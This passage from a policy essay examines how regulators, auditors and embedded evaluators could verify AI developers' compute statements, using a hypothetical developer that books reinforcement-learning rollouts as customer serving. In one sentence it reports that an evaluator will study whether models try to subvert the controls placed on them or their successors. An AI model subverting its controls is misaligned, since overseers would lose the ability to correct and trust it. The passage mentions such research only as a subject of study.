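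Public companies have to report on each line of business using the measures their managers rely on. *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025), an earlier post from the same project, proposes extending this principle to operating figures. Managers at an AI developer presumably review how many chips go to training, experiments and customers before they allocate more, so by the post's reasoning investors should see that breakdown too. The post's list covers usage, safety and performance but not this breakdown, and it separately asks for disclosure of what companies optimize their models for during reinforcement learning.

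The SEC has some leverage because it reviews a company's filing before the shares go on sale and can ask for more information. But its job is to protect investors, who care much more about a $9.9 billion quarterly computing bill than about whether one model used 9.9 × 10^25 or 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Who could check the statement

Financial auditors are the obvious candidates to check a company's total compute. They already examine bills, leases and depreciation, so they could confirm how many chips the company paid for and whether its compute statement matches its accounts. They are less suited to checking how the total is divided into categories. Deciding whether a batch of generated text was used to train a model, for example, requires engineers to trace files and read training logs.

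The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the compute, training time and energy it used, and to give relevant information on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Article 91 lets the Commission request further documents. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers record the chips allocated to each training phase, the utilization they measured, the estimation method, the training time and the model's architecture.

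All of those records describe the model, so none would include the 240 million hours under "customer serving". The AI Office would need the rest of the statement to see them, and it's less clear that a request about one model can cover all of the company's computing. Erben and colleagues also concede that document requests can't detect fraud. The office can compare a developer's figures with each other, but to verify them directly, it or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware. An employee who knows about a false label may be more useful than another document, and the Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report violations.

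Evaluators who work inside AI companies could see more than either. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It says Anthropic can't publish commercially sensitive information, such as compute and training information, and offers evaluators' access as the alternative. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that embedded evaluators would monitor measures such as its own breakdown of how it allocates compute. The evaluators' work at Anthropic therefore covers at least some compute records.

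Checking a breakdown is easier than checking a model's total, though. If the hypothetical developer booked its rollouts as serving, an evaluator who added up its labels would conclude that 37% of chip-hours went to customers, even though some of those hours were rollouts. To catch this, the evaluator would have to trace a sample of jobs from the scheduler logs, and Anthropic hasn't announced a review of that kind.

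The announced subjects of OpenAI's embedded assessments don't include its compute accounts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Someone who studies training that closely might come across a mislabeled job, but neither team is assigned to look for one. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that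 the access appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Embedded evaluation is new, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The same should apply to anyone who certifies a compute statement, since one finding could make a model subject to costly duties.

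The most practical arrangement would probably have financial auditors confirm the total, have technical evaluators trace a sample of chip-hours to the models built with them, and let a regulator demand records that the company didn't offer.

### Cost, secrets and categories that age

Detailed accounting costs money. Erben and colleagues note that developers' current estimates may involve less documentation than a regulator would need, and that verification makes monitoring systems more complex. Their 20% allowance for minor operations would save work, but it would also exempt the hypothetical developer's rollouts, the line item that matters. A better allowance would shrink as a model approached a threshold.

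Regulators could save more by exempting small companies altogether. A company with a million H100-hours a year can perform at most 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the peak rate used in the EU's example. It can't reach even the lower threshold of 10^25 within the year unless it builds on someone else's weights, so a regulator would learn very little from its full statement.

Trade secrets are a more serious objection. A rival could learn from the full statement how a developer balances pretraining against reinforcement learning, and weekly figures might show when the next model was due. *Practical Principles* also recognizes that itemized reports could create security problems. A developer could instead publish a summary and give the detailed version to a regulator in confidence. This is the invented developer's summary, rounded to whole percentages:

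| Share of chip-hours | Correct labels | Rollouts booked as serving | Rollouts booked as experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | 59% | 53% | 59% |
| Customer serving | 31% | 37% | 31% |
| Idle or out of service | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even this short version changes noticeably when rollouts are relabeled as "customer serving", and it reveals little about how the developer trains its models. Relabeling rollouts as "experiments" doesn't change it at all, so someone with access to the confidential version would have to check for that.

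With confidential review, the public also has to trust the reviewer. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the assessment of its research, and whether METR's findings depended on the redactions. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

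A reviewer could certify a compute total more easily than a judgment about the pace of research. It could report whether a named model's training used more or less than 10^26 FLOP, what share of chip-hours it had traced, and whether the developer had withheld any records. None of this would reveal how the developer trained the model. The public would still have to trust the reviewer, but it would know exactly what the reviewer had confirmed.

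Fixed categories can also become outdated. A statement drawn up in 2023 might not have had a line for rollouts. *Practical Principles* recommends regular updates to accounting standards. Between updates, developers could put new kinds of work on an "other" line, with a description and a limit of perhaps 2% of capacity. For the invented developer, that limit would be 13 million chip-hours, too small to hide its roughly 33 million chip-hours of rollouts.
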